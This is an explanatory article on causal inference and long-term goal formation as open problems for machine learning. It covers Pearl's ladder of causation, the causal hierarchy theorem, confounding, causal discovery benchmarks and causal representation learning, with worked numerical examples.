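# Causal inference and long-term goals as open problems for learning systems

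## What do causal inference and goal formation ask of a learning system?

Causal inference means finding out what causes what, and so predicting what an action would change. Goal formation is how a person or a machine forms goals and turns distant ones into things to do now. Planning requires both, because a plan depends on predicting the effects of one's own actions. Researchers in artificial intelligence have listed one or the other as an unsolved problem since 1961, and they still disagree about whether present methods will be enough.

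### How a machine learns from data

A learning system is a program that gets most of its behaviour by adjusting to data rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. The adjustable part is usually a neural network, which consists of simple numerical units joined by connections of varying strength. Training changes those strengths a little at a time to improve a score.

In prediction from examples, the score measures how well the network guesses a known answer. Engineers give the network a photograph and the right label, or a passage of text and the word that came next, and each training step makes the right answer a little more probable. The trained network estimates P(y | x), the probability of an answer y given an input x.

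In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards without being shown the correct actions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, describes a loop in which an agent picks an action and its environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. The Gureckis Lab, a psychology research group, compares the reward to a grade, from which students learn how well they did but not what they should have written. The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it observes into what it does. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, between acting and the goal. Some algorithms learn a policy directly. Others first learn a world model, meaning anything in a system that lets it predict the results of actions, and use it to plan. The language models behind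 current chatbots are trained first to predict the next word in a very large body of text and then on rewards.

### A barometer and a storm

A falling barometer often comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this example, which goes back to Jeffrey in 1969, to show what goes wrong when correlation is treated as causation. A drop in air pressure both lowers the barometer and brings the storm, so air pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate. Correlation also has no direction, so if a low reading makes a storm more probable, it follows mathematically that a storm makes a low reading more probable.

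A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value from its causes and from chance. In a weather model with invented numbers, air pressure is low on 200 days out of 1,000. The barometer reads low on 95% of the low-pressure days and, by error, on 5% of the others. A storm breaks on 70% of the low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. Leaving the barometer reading out of the equation for the storm represents the assumption that barometers don't cause storms.

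Each equation in a structural model runs one way, from causes to effect. Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who did much to develop these models, complained in an interview with the Atlantic that ordinary algebra cannot express this direction because its equations can be read both ways. The blog post *Judea Pearl's mysterious claim* (2018) objects that state machines, the mathematical descriptions of systems that step from one state to the next, do express direction. The objection seems fair on this point, but the structural model also includes a rule for what happens when somebody interferes.

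That rule matters for the second and third levels of the ladder of causation, Pearl's (2018) classification of causal questions in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Pearl holds that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

| Rung | Notation | Question about the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(y \| x) | The barometer reads low. How likely is a storm? |
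| Intervention (doing) | P(y \| do(x)) | Someone pushes the needle down to low. How likely is a storm? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | A storm broke yesterday under low pressure. Would it have broken under normal pressure? |

Counting is enough to answer the first question. Over 1,000 days, the barometer reads low 230 times, 190 of them on low-pressure days and 40 by error. Storms break on 137 of those 230 days, or about 60%, compared with 22% of all days. A forecaster who only wants to know whether to issue a warning needs nothing more.

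An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable from outside and so cuts its link to its usual causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), this means replacing the equation for that variable with the chosen value and leaving every other equation alone. Holding the needle at "low" doesn't change the equations for pressure and storm, so the chance of a storm is 22%. An experimenter checking this would have to keep the air pressure from influencing how she set the needle, or the old correlation would remain. In the encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability*, she uses a randomizing device to choose the setting, for the same reason that doctors randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo.

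A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this very case had something been different, and knowing how often each outcome occurs under each condition may not settle it. Suppose the storm equation includes chance as a daily draw of a number between 0 and 100, and that on low-pressure days a storm breaks when the draw is under 70. On other days, one version of the equation has a storm break when the draw is under 10, and a second version when it is over 90. Both versions give storms on 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, so no record or experiment on air pressure could distinguish them. Yesterday had low pressure and a storm, so the draw was under 70. Under the first version, there is a one in seven chance, about 14%, that the draw was also under 10 and the storm would have come anyway, while under the second there is no chance. Pearl's illustration is a drug trial,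 in which nobody can go back and watch the treated patients go untreated. He states that experiments alone cannot answer any retrospective question, though in the weather example they do confine the answer to between 0 and 14%. Courts ask counterfactual questions whenever they try to establish whether an injury would have happened but for what the defendant did.

### Three senses of goal formation

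"Forming a goal" covers three largely separate abilities. Goal decomposition means breaking a given distant goal into subgoals. For example, a traveller with a noon flight works backwards and plans to pack the night before and take a taxi at nine. Goal inference means working out an unstated goal from the situation, as when a man sees his neighbour at her front door with both arms full of shopping and opens it for her. Goal origination means choosing a goal that nobody set or implied, as when a retired accountant takes up the cello though nothing in her circumstances called for it.

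The 1983 video game Frostbite shows how hard it can be to separate the three. The player hops across moving ice floes to collect the pieces of an igloo and must get inside before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), a long critique by cognitive scientists, compared human players with DQN, a reinforcement learning system from 2015 that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. DQN played for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practiced for roughly two hours. Two of the cognitive scientists watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched the professional within 20 minutes.

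Frostbite supplies many of its own subgoals, since it awards points for each floe. Without those points, Lake and colleagues note, DQN would have had to act at random until it happened to complete an igloo. People can infer from the screen that the goal is to build the igloo. They can also play for other goals, and the critique lists several, such as getting the lowest possible score, barely beating a friend, or touching every floe exactly once. DQN would have needed retraining for each. Lake and colleagues describe this human ability as being able "to invent or accept new goals", but inventing a goal and accepting one are different. A player who accepts a friend's suggestion to aim for the lowest score needs flexibility, but it was the friend who came up with the goal.

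Machines have long since matched human scores on Atari games. Lake and colleagues reported that a successor to DQN reached 96% of the professional's score on Frostbite, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Agent57 needed far more play than any person could fit into a lifetime, and its designers still decided what would count as reward.

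### The goal comes from the designer

This was true of the first problem-solving programs as well. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s, proved theorems by working backwards from each theorem to simpler statements that would imply it. It produced its own subgoals, but a person gave it the theorem to prove.

Marvin Minsky made the assumption explicit in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 survey of the field. He took the problems he discussed to be "well defined", meaning that each came with a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution was acceptable. He wrote that a computer does, in a sense, only what its programmers tell it to do, but that they can tell it to search for a solution they do not know themselves. The machine may therefore find the method, but the test of success still comes from outside it.

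Reinforcement learning keeps this arrangement but changes who applies the test. In Minsky's account, a "Trainer" watches the machine and rewards what it likes. The Trainer needs to recognise success, failure or improvement, but not to know how to solve the problem. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise place the calculation of reward in the environment, because an agent must not be able to change it at will. Their answer to whether one number can represent a goal is "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

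Minsky saw a way for a machine to depend less on its Trainer. It could learn which signals tend to come before the Trainer's rewards and treat those signals as rewards in themselves. In time it might do without the Trainer, though he saw a risk that its values would drift and become useless. He also suggested an extra reward for correctly predicting something new, which he expected to produce behaviour that looked like curiosity. Both proposals move towards machines that originate their own goals, but the problem is then not well defined in Minsky's terms, because there is no agreed test of whether a goal nobody set was a good one to choose.

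### How the two problems got onto the lists

Minsky's survey also introduced the problem of long-term goals, which it called the credit-assignment problem. The problem is to decide which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game, and the result does not show which of them were good. Minsky quoted Newell's doubt that "win, lose or draw" contains enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. Newell proposed breaking the problem into parts and reinforcing the subgoals whenever the machine reached the goal above them. On this view, the difficulty of learning from a distant outcome is part of the difficulty of breaking a goal into subgoals, because a machine that can't do the second will have trouble with the first.

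Causal inference joined the lists later, at least as a criticism of learning systems. In 2016, Lake and colleagues drew on psychology to argue that neural networks lacked several ingredients, including the ability to build causal models and an infant's sense of how objects and other people behave. Two years later, Pearl argued from mathematics that almost all machine learning worked on the bottom rung of the ladder of causation, and that a better training objective would not change this as long as the system only optimized some property of the observed data. His example was a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Past sales aren't enough to predict this, because earlier price rises happened under other conditions and customers may react differently to this one. He claimed that no learning machine of the time could answer such a question about an intervention it had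 not met before. Language models now readily answer these questions in prose, but researchers dispute how much causal reasoning they use to do so.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gave engineers a more practical reason to care about causality by linking it to the failure of learned systems outside their training conditions. For example, a network that has learned to forecast storms from a barometer does well until someone carries the barometer up a mountain. Pressure falls with height, so the network forecasts a storm under a clear sky. Its training didn't separate the pressure changes that bring storms from those that don't.

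*Working List of Hard Problems in AI*, which James Manyika last updated in June 2023 for the research programme AI2050, includes causal reasoning and the broad term "agent cognition" among the capabilities AI still lacks. It does not list long-term goals by name. Goals appear only in the section on safety, which includes the danger that a system will have the wrong goal or that its goal will drift. Causal reasoning is therefore the more established challenge, with a settled name and a body of theory, while the difficulties with goals are scattered under credit assignment, planning and safety. There is also much less literature on origination than on the other two senses.

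### Two meanings of "open"

Credit assignment over long horizons is an open problem, meaning that nobody knows a general method for solving it. Existing methods work in some settings and fail in others, and no known result rules out a better one. More computing power, better training tasks, or a new idea might be enough. A system that succeeded across a wide range of tasks would solve the problem, or come close.

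"Open" can also mean that the available data are provably insufficient. Suppose the air pressure column is deleted from the 1,000 days of weather records. The remaining readings and storms fit both the true model and a rival model in which low readings cause storms. If someone holds the needle down, the true model predicts storms on 22% of days and the rival predicts 60%. A million more days of records would make both figures more precise but would not show which is right. The effect is not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely. Pearl writes that passive observation cannot yield such answers "regardless of how big the data", and a later result, the causal hierarchy theorem, makes this claim exact.

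A proof of this kind applies only to a system that has no other source of information. A robot that can push the needle has another source, and so does a network whose training text includes a physics book, because the people who wrote the book had already done the experiments. Pearl allows for this, noting that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things. A machine can therefore give correct answers about causes without contradicting the proof, but the proof is a reason to ask whether the extra information came from experiments, built-in assumptions, or people who already knew the answers.

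## Why can't cause and effect be learned from observation alone?

With the pressure column deleted, two models of the weather match every barometer reading and every storm but give different predictions for what would happen if someone held the needle down. Different causal models can fit the same observations equally well even when there are only two variables, each with two possible values.

### Three explanations of one survey

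Suppose a survey records whether each person takes a daily vitamin (X=1 if so, X=0 if not) and whether the person is in good health (Y=1 if so, Y=0 if not). Half of the people take the vitamin, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Among those who take it, 80% are healthy, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8, and among the rest 20% are healthy, so P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2.

Different causal models can produce the same observations. Suppose a survey finds that half of people take a vitamin, and that 80% of those who take it are healthy, against 20% of those who don't. At least three structural causal models fit these results. In the first, the vitamin works. A fair coin decides who takes it, and taking it raises a person's chance of being healthy from 20% to 80%. In the second, healthy people are more likely to take the vitamin. A fair coin decides who is healthy, and 80% of healthy people take the vitamin, against 20% of unhealthy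 people. In the third, income affects both and the vitamin does nothing. Half of people are well off, exactly those people take the vitamin, and 80% of them are healthy, against 20% of the rest.

| Model | Healthy among those who take it, P(Y=1 \| X=1) | Healthy if everybody took it, P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) |
|---|---|---|
| The vitamin improves health | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Good health leads people to take the vitamin | 0.8 | 0.5 |
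| Income drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Making everybody take the vitamin replaces the equation for X with X=1. If the vitamin works, X appears in the equation for Y, and the share of healthy people rises to 80%. In the other two models, X doesn't appear in the equation for Y, so the share stays at 50%.

The survey does narrow the answer somewhat. Of those surveyed, 40% take the vitamin and are healthy, and 10% take it and are unhealthy. Making everybody take it would change nothing for these two groups. The survey doesn't show how the other 50% would respond, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) could be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. By the same reasoning, the share of healthy people if nobody took the vitamin lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The vitamin could therefore raise the share of healthy people by up to 80 percentage points or lower it by up to 20, so we can't tell from the survey whether it helps or harms.

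### The causal hierarchy theorem

This might look like an unlucky example, but Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that it is the normal case. They compare structural causal models that share the same observed variables. Write M ∼₁ M′ if two models agree on every question about association, M ∼₂ M′ if they agree on every question about interventions, and M ∼₃ M′ if they agree on every counterfactual. Now let M* be the true model. Level 2 "collapses" to level 1 if, for every model M,

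M* ∼₁ M implies M* ∼₂ M.

If observations alone determined cause and effect, any model that fit the records would also predict the results of experiments, and nobody would need to run them. Similarly, level 3 (counterfactuals) collapses to level 2 (interventions) if models that agree on all interventions must also agree on all counterfactuals.

By the causal hierarchy theorem, the set of models in which any such collapse occurs has measure zero. Measure generalises length and area. A single point on a line has length zero, so a dart thrown at the line has no chance of hitting exactly that point, even though the point exists. In the same way, a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of having a collapse. This is what "almost always" means in the statement that the levels almost always differ.

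Real systems can be among the exceptions, because nature need not draw its mechanisms from a smooth distribution. If a fair coin decides X and Y copies X, for example, observations and experiments on that system together determine the answer to every counterfactual question. But such exceptions exist only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that level 2 (interventions) never collapses to level 1 (observations). *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives the same result in another form, that the map from interventional facts to observational ones is never one-to-one.

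The proof constructs an alternative to any given model. If some of the observed variables depend on each other, the alternative has one hidden variable that sets all of them at once. Both models give every observation the same probability, but in the alternative, intervening on one observed variable never affects another. The income model works this way.

Two variables can be uncorrelated in the records even when one affects the other. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which each patient has two hidden fair coins. Patients are treated when their coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. Half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated, so the records show no correlation. But the treatment would also cure patients whose coins land tails and then heads, who never normally receive it because their coins don't match. Treating everybody would raise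 the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

This proves Pearl's principle that answering a question on one level requires information from that level or a higher one. More computing time doesn't remove this requirement. Bareinboim and colleagues add that causal inference can still be possible, because people can bring in assumptions about the system. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe the field as requiring assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistical analysis. In practice, the questions are how much a given assumption can establish and how anyone would know that it holds.

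### Markov equivalence

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Suppose the true graph has no loops or hidden common causes, and two variables are independent only when the shape of the graph makes them so, an assumption called faithfulness. Observation then reveals part of the graph but often not all of it.

For example, suppose a rumour is either "yes" or "no", and people mishear it one time in ten. Ann may have started it and told Bob, who told Carol. Carol may have started it and told Bob, who told Ann. Or Bob may have started it and told both. In each case, once you know Bob's version, Ann's gives no further information about Carol's. The three stories are Markov equivalent, meaning that their graphs imply the same set of independences. If a coin toss decides the original rumour, each combination of yes and no also occurs with the same frequency in all three.

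The three stories still differ in what happens when someone intervenes. If Ann started the chain and somebody makes her believe "yes", Carol ends up believing "yes" 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two correct hearings, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two errors that cancel out). In the other two stories, Carol's belief doesn't depend on Ann's, so she believes "yes" 50% of the time. Bareinboim and colleagues use a pair of chains like these to show that independences alone can't support causal conclusions.

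Other graph shapes do leave a trace in the data. An alarm that goes off for burglars and for earthquakes has two independent causes. Once it is ringing, though, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, since the earthquake already explains the noise. Two arrows that meet at a shared effect, from causes with no direct link between them, form an unshielded collider. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders. The 25 possible graphs on three variables fall into 11 equivalence classes. The vitamin survey has only one link and therefore no collider, so observation can't show the link's direction at all.

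Faithfulness can also fail, and nobody can test it in general. For example, a good thermostat makes the furnace burn more gas on cold days, which keeps the room at 20 degrees. The records would show no correlation between the gas burned and the room's temperature, although the gas heats the room.

### What an experiment adds, and how many it takes

A randomised experiment, in which a coin toss decides who takes the vitamin, would show whether it works. If it does, 80% of those assigned to take it would be healthy, compared with 20% of the others. If it doesn't, 50% of each group would be healthy. The experimenter doesn't need to know which hidden causes exist, because none of them can affect the coin toss. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this method in the 1930s.

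Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which observational data mislead because treatment isn't assigned at random. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this invented population develops only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everybody took it, and 40% if nobody did. The drug helps the resistant patients and harms everyone else, but it looks beneficial in general because doctors give it mostly to the patients it helps.

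Randomising a variable hides whatever normally influences it. If the vitamin trial found no effect, it would not show whether health leads people to take vitamins or income influences both. Finding out would take another experiment, on health or income.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number of experiments needed, in the worst case, to identify a whole causal graph. If each experiment randomises only one variable, a graph of n > 2 variables can require n − 1 experiments. If each experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, the worst case falls to log₂(n) + 1, rounded down.

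An example with eight variables, labelled 000 to 111, shows why the number falls so far. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and the third every variable whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in some digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone, which shows whether the randomised variable affects the other. Variable 111 is randomised every time, so these experiments can't show what affects it, and a round of plain observation fills this gap. The total is four, against seven with one variable randomised at a time. With 1,000 variables, it would be 10 against 999.

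These counts assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback and no bias in which cases enter the data, and that each experiment is large enough to reveal every independence exactly. The worst case is a graph in which every pair of variables is directly linked, and sparser graphs often need fewer experiments. The larger difficulty is that many experiments are impossible. Biologists can suppress several genes at once, but researchers can't randomly assign people to be rich.

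### Adjusting for a common cause

Knowledge of the causal graph can sometimes replace an experiment that is impossible to run. The standard example is a comparison of kidney-stone treatments that British doctors published in 1986. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), and a less invasive keyhole procedure succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%).

| | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
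| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of the open surgery cases but only 23% of the keyhole cases. Stone size is a confounder because it influenced both the choice of treatment and the result.

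Pearl's back-door criterion states when adjusting for such variables is enough. A back-door path is any route through the graph between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, such as treatment ← stone size → success. A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that X affects. Then

P(Y=y | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z).

The ordinary success rate P(Y=y | X=x) is the same sum, but with each group weighted by P(Z=z | X=x), the share of that stone size among patients who had this treatment. The back-door formula uses the share among all patients, which is 51% for small stones (357 of 700) and 49% for large ones. For surgery this gives 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833. For the keyhole procedure it gives 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779. With this adjustment, surgery is about five points better than the keyhole procedure,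 whereas the ordinary rates made it look about five points worse.

Splitting the data into groups is not always safer. Suppose the same counts came from a study in which the rows recorded whether the patient got an infection after treatment, and the choice of treatment affected the risk of infection. There would be no back-door path through infection, and adjusting for it would remove part of the treatment's effect. The overall rates of 78% and 83% would then be the right ones to compare, and the keyhole procedure would be better. Because the numbers are identical in the two studies, no calculation on them can show which reading is correct. We can tell only by knowing that doctors assess the stone before they choose a treatment.

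The adjusted figures are also correct only if there is no other back-door path. If frailer patients received one of the treatments more often and also recovered less well, the adjusted figures would be off by an unknown amount, and the table would not show the error.

### Clues in the noise

Assumptions about chance can also distinguish cause from effect when the data alone cannot. Suppose X is a die roll and Y is X plus a coin toss worth 0 or 1. Whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1, so the randomness in Y doesn't depend on X. In the other direction, the randomness in X does depend on Y, because X must be 1 when Y is 1 and 6 when Y is 7, but has two possible values otherwise. If we assume that noise is independent of the cause, only the direction from X to Y fits.

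This clue isn't always there. In the vitamin survey, the noise looks the same in both directions. The clue also disappears when effects are linear and the noise follows a bell curve (Gaussian noise). *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) reviews the conditions under which the graph is identifiable. Linear effects with non-Gaussian noise are enough, and so are strictly non-linear effects with added noise, provided there are no hidden confounders. For linear effects with Gaussian noise, the noise variances must be equal or known. That last condition depends on the units of measurement, which turned out to matter a lot for how researchers tested their algorithms.

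### Benchmarks that a sorting rule could solve

Causal discovery is the task of recovering the causal graph from a table of data. A person has already chosen the table's columns, and finding suitable variables in raw data such as pixels is a further problem. Researchers rarely know the true graph of a real system, so they usually test algorithms on simulated data. They generate a random graph, give each arrow a random strength, add noise, and check how much of the graph an algorithm recovers.

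Reisach and colleagues found that in such simulations the variance of the variables tends to grow along the arrows, because each variable combines variation from its causes with its own. They defined varsortability as the fraction of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives the causal order, and 0.5 is chance. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice. They also wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent algorithms that search for a graph by gradual numerical optimisation.

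Changing a variable's units can reverse the arrow that NOTEARS infers, because the algorithm looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error. Suppose A has variance 1 and B equals 1.5 times A plus noise of variance 1, so that B has variance 3.25. The graph A → B leaves an error of 1 for A and 1 for B, or 2 in total. The graph B → A leaves 3.25 for B and about 0.31 for A, or about 3.56 in total, so the algorithm correctly picks A → B. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100. The total errors become 101 for A → B and about 34 for B → A, so the algorithm wrongly picks B → A.

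When Reisach and colleagues standardised the data, rescaling every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse, and neither algorithm recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class. On real measurements of protein signalling in cells, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance. High scores on the simulations were therefore weak evidence that the algorithms would work on real data.

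Standardising a finished dataset removes the variance clue, but correlations between neighbouring variables still give a clue to the causal order. They grow stronger further along the arrows, as inherited variation increasingly outweighs the noise. Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, prevent this by rescaling each variable as the simulation generates it, before it influences anything else. Sorting by variance then fails by construction, and in their tests sorting by how well the other variables predict each one mostly failed too. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) presents another generator designed to make variance uninformative on average.

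Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems. Of these, 1,000 are random, 100 are modelled on real processes, such as how wildfire smoke leads to symptoms, and 100 are built around scientific formulas. All methods receive standardised tables of data. The main score, F1, combines the share of proposed causal arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, and a perfect graph scores 1. On the random systems, using observations alone, NOTEARS and a control that puts the variables in random order both scored 0.28, although the NOTEARS graphs needed about half as many corrections.

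The best method, *FoundCause* (2026), is a neural network that learned causal discovery from many simulated systems. It scored 0.62 on the random systems, 0.63 on the process models and 0.52 on the formula-based ones. These scores are well above the control, which suggests that learning from many known systems helps. But Li and colleagues caution that a pretrained network may do well partly because its training systems resemble the test systems, and that strong results on one family often don't carry over to another. They have held back half of their systems and plan to add new ones, since any public test can end up in the next model's training data.

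Real data remain harder. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested causal discovery methods on data from 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Experts had judged which of 71 kinds of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in the accounts. The score was the probability that a method ranks a direct link above a pair with no direct link, so guessing scores 0.5. For each action, the discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, even though the researchers had tuned most of them on the experts' answers. A simple measure of correlation over time scored 0.82.

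Even the 0.82 is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignored the companies' data and favoured account items that experts had linked to other actions scored 0.86. When the researchers ranked the links to each account item separately, which removes the advantage of favouring such items, correlation scored 0.64 and no discovery method exceeded 0.58.

The data are partly responsible for the poor results, so a low score here doesn't prove that an algorithm is at fault. Of the 222 direct links, 132 involve actions too rare for a simple comparison to detect a small effect reliably, and the experts were unanimous on only 95. Simulated data still can't replace such tests. *Composable Causality* (2026), a toolkit for generating simulated data, recommends using simulated results to diagnose methods rather than to confirm that they work.

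### Experiments that other people have done

The causal hierarchy theorem concerns data drawn from the system itself, such as the rows of the vitamin survey. A sentence in a medical journal can instead report the result of an experiment. If it reports that researchers assigned the vitamin by coin toss and that half of each group was healthy, it gives P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5, a fact on the second level of the ladder. Readers who trust the report can rule out the model in which the vitamin works, without running their own trial. They still can't tell whether health or income explains the survey, because the trial didn't test that.

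Text contains many such reports, along with mistaken ones and ones about populations unlike the reader's. A separate question is whether a language model trained on them reasons with these facts or only repeats them.

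## Can a system find the causal variables in raw data by itself?

The barometer readings, the vitamin survey and the kidney-stone results all came as tables, so somebody had already decided what to measure. A camera produces only a grid of coloured dots, and no single dot causes a storm or knocks over a cup. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observe that most research on causality starts with the causal variables already given. They call for work on causal representation learning, which means finding the causal variables and the links between them from raw data such as pixels.

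The problem can be written as x = g(z), where x is the observation, such as all the pixel values in a photograph, and z is a much shorter list of causal variables, such as the brightness of each lamp in the room. The variables in z follow a structural causal model, so one may affect another. The mixing function g turns their values into the picture. The learner has only the pictures and must work out both z and g.

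Schölkopf and colleagues expect two benefits: reliability when conditions change, which the storm-forecasting network lacked when someone carried its barometer up a mountain, and reuse of what the system has already learned. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis holds that a change in the world usually alters only a few causal mechanisms. If someone replaces the bulb in a red lamp, the blue lamp and the camera work as before. A system with a separate variable for each object would have to relearn only the red lamp, while a system whose variables each combined several parts of the room would have to relearn most of its variables.

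### Why pictures alone don't determine the variables

Suppose a red lamp and a blue lamp light a room, and a camera takes a photograph each time somebody resets both at random. Let r and b be the brightness of each lamp, measured from its average. Suppose r and b are independent and each follows a bell curve with variance 1. Now define two other variables:

s = (r + b)/√2 and d = (r − b)/√2.

Roughly, s is how bright the room is and d is how red it is. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for bell curves means that they are independent. So s and d have the same distribution as r and b. Another function can produce the same photographs from s and d as g does from r and b, by computing r = (s + d)/√2 and b = (s − d)/√2 and then applying g. So no number of photographs favours one description over the other. The pair s and d is r and b with the axes turned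 by 45 degrees, and every other angle gives another pair that fits equally well.

This particular ambiguity disappears for linear mixing if the variables don't follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions), as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains. Suppose each lamp's brightness is equally likely to be anywhere between off and full. When s is at its maximum, both lamps must be at full, so d must be zero. At intermediate values of s, d can vary widely. So s and d are dependent, and a learner that looks for independent variables will reject them and find r and b. This method, independent component analysis, is decades old.

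Cameras don't mix linearly, however, and for general non-linear mixing the ambiguity returns in a worse form. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a construction that Hyvärinen and Pajunen published in 1999. For any two variables, it produces a function of both that is independent of the first. For example, each person's weight can be converted to a percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. Height and the percentile therefore pass the test for independent components. So do weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight. A learner that relied only on independence could therefore treat any measured quantity as one of the underlying variables.

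*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for the neural networks that researchers were then training to separate the factors behind images. It showed that learning separate factors from unlabelled examples is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. The experiments agreed with the proof, since without some labels there was no way found to tell which trained networks had separated the factors well. They also gave no clear sign that better separation let a network learn later tasks from fewer examples, which casts some doubt on the promise of reuse.

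The causal version is harder still, because causes usually depend on each other and a learner can't even assume independence.

### What can restore the answer

Interventions help because they change some variables and leave others alone. Suppose someone turns up only the red lamp, by one unit. In the first description, the average of r rises by 1 and b stays the same. In the second, s and d both rise by 0.71. A learner that prefers the description in which fewer variables change will choose r and b.

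That preference leads to a different choice if the room has a master dimmer that adjusts both lamps together. Using the dimmer changes s and leaves d alone, so the learner would choose overall brightness and redness. This isn't clearly a mistake, because brightness is the variable that matters to someone who has only the dimmer. Schölkopf and colleagues argue more generally that the right level of detail depends on the task and on which interventions are possible.

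Time order and a second sensor can also distinguish r and b from mixtures of them. If the red lamp flickers quickly and the blue one drifts slowly, any mixture contains both patterns, while r and b each contain only one. If a second sensor responds only to red light, the information it shares with the camera is r.

Researchers also use several environments, meaning datasets from the same system under different conditions. Many theorems assume that each environment changes a single variable, or cuts that variable off from its usual causes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) drops both assumptions. An environment may change several variables at once, and may change how a variable responds to its causes without cutting the link. The learner need not know which variables changed. The paper does assume that each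 variable equals a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. With enough varied environments, the data then determine the whole causal graph, and each variable up to mixing with certain direct causes.

The proof uses third derivatives to find the direction of causation. In the logarithm of the joint probability density, a variable z that affects no other variable appears only in a term like −(z − f(causes))²/2σ². The second derivative of this term with respect to z is constant, so the third is zero. A variable that affects others also appears in their equations, where a non-linear function generally makes the third derivative non-zero. The learner can therefore identify the last variable in the causal order, remove it, and repeat. An earlier method that used only second derivatives could recover at most a Markov equivalence class.

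The theorem requires many different environments. With five variables that are all directly linked, the first of its two conditions on the environments already requires 21 of them, and the second requires more. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so fewer environments might be enough. Still, few laboratories have 21 suitably different versions of one system.

### What counts as a correct answer

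No theorem of this kind guarantees that a system will recover r and b exactly, because the pictures cannot show which lamp comes first, what unit to use, or which direction counts as brighter. A system that reports −3b as its first variable and 0.5r as its second has still found the lamps, and this is called recovery "up to permutation and rescaling". A looser standard lets each learned variable be any smooth, reversible function of one true variable, so r³ would do in place of r. An even looser standard requires a learner to recover only a group of variables, which it may mix with each other but not with variables outside the group.

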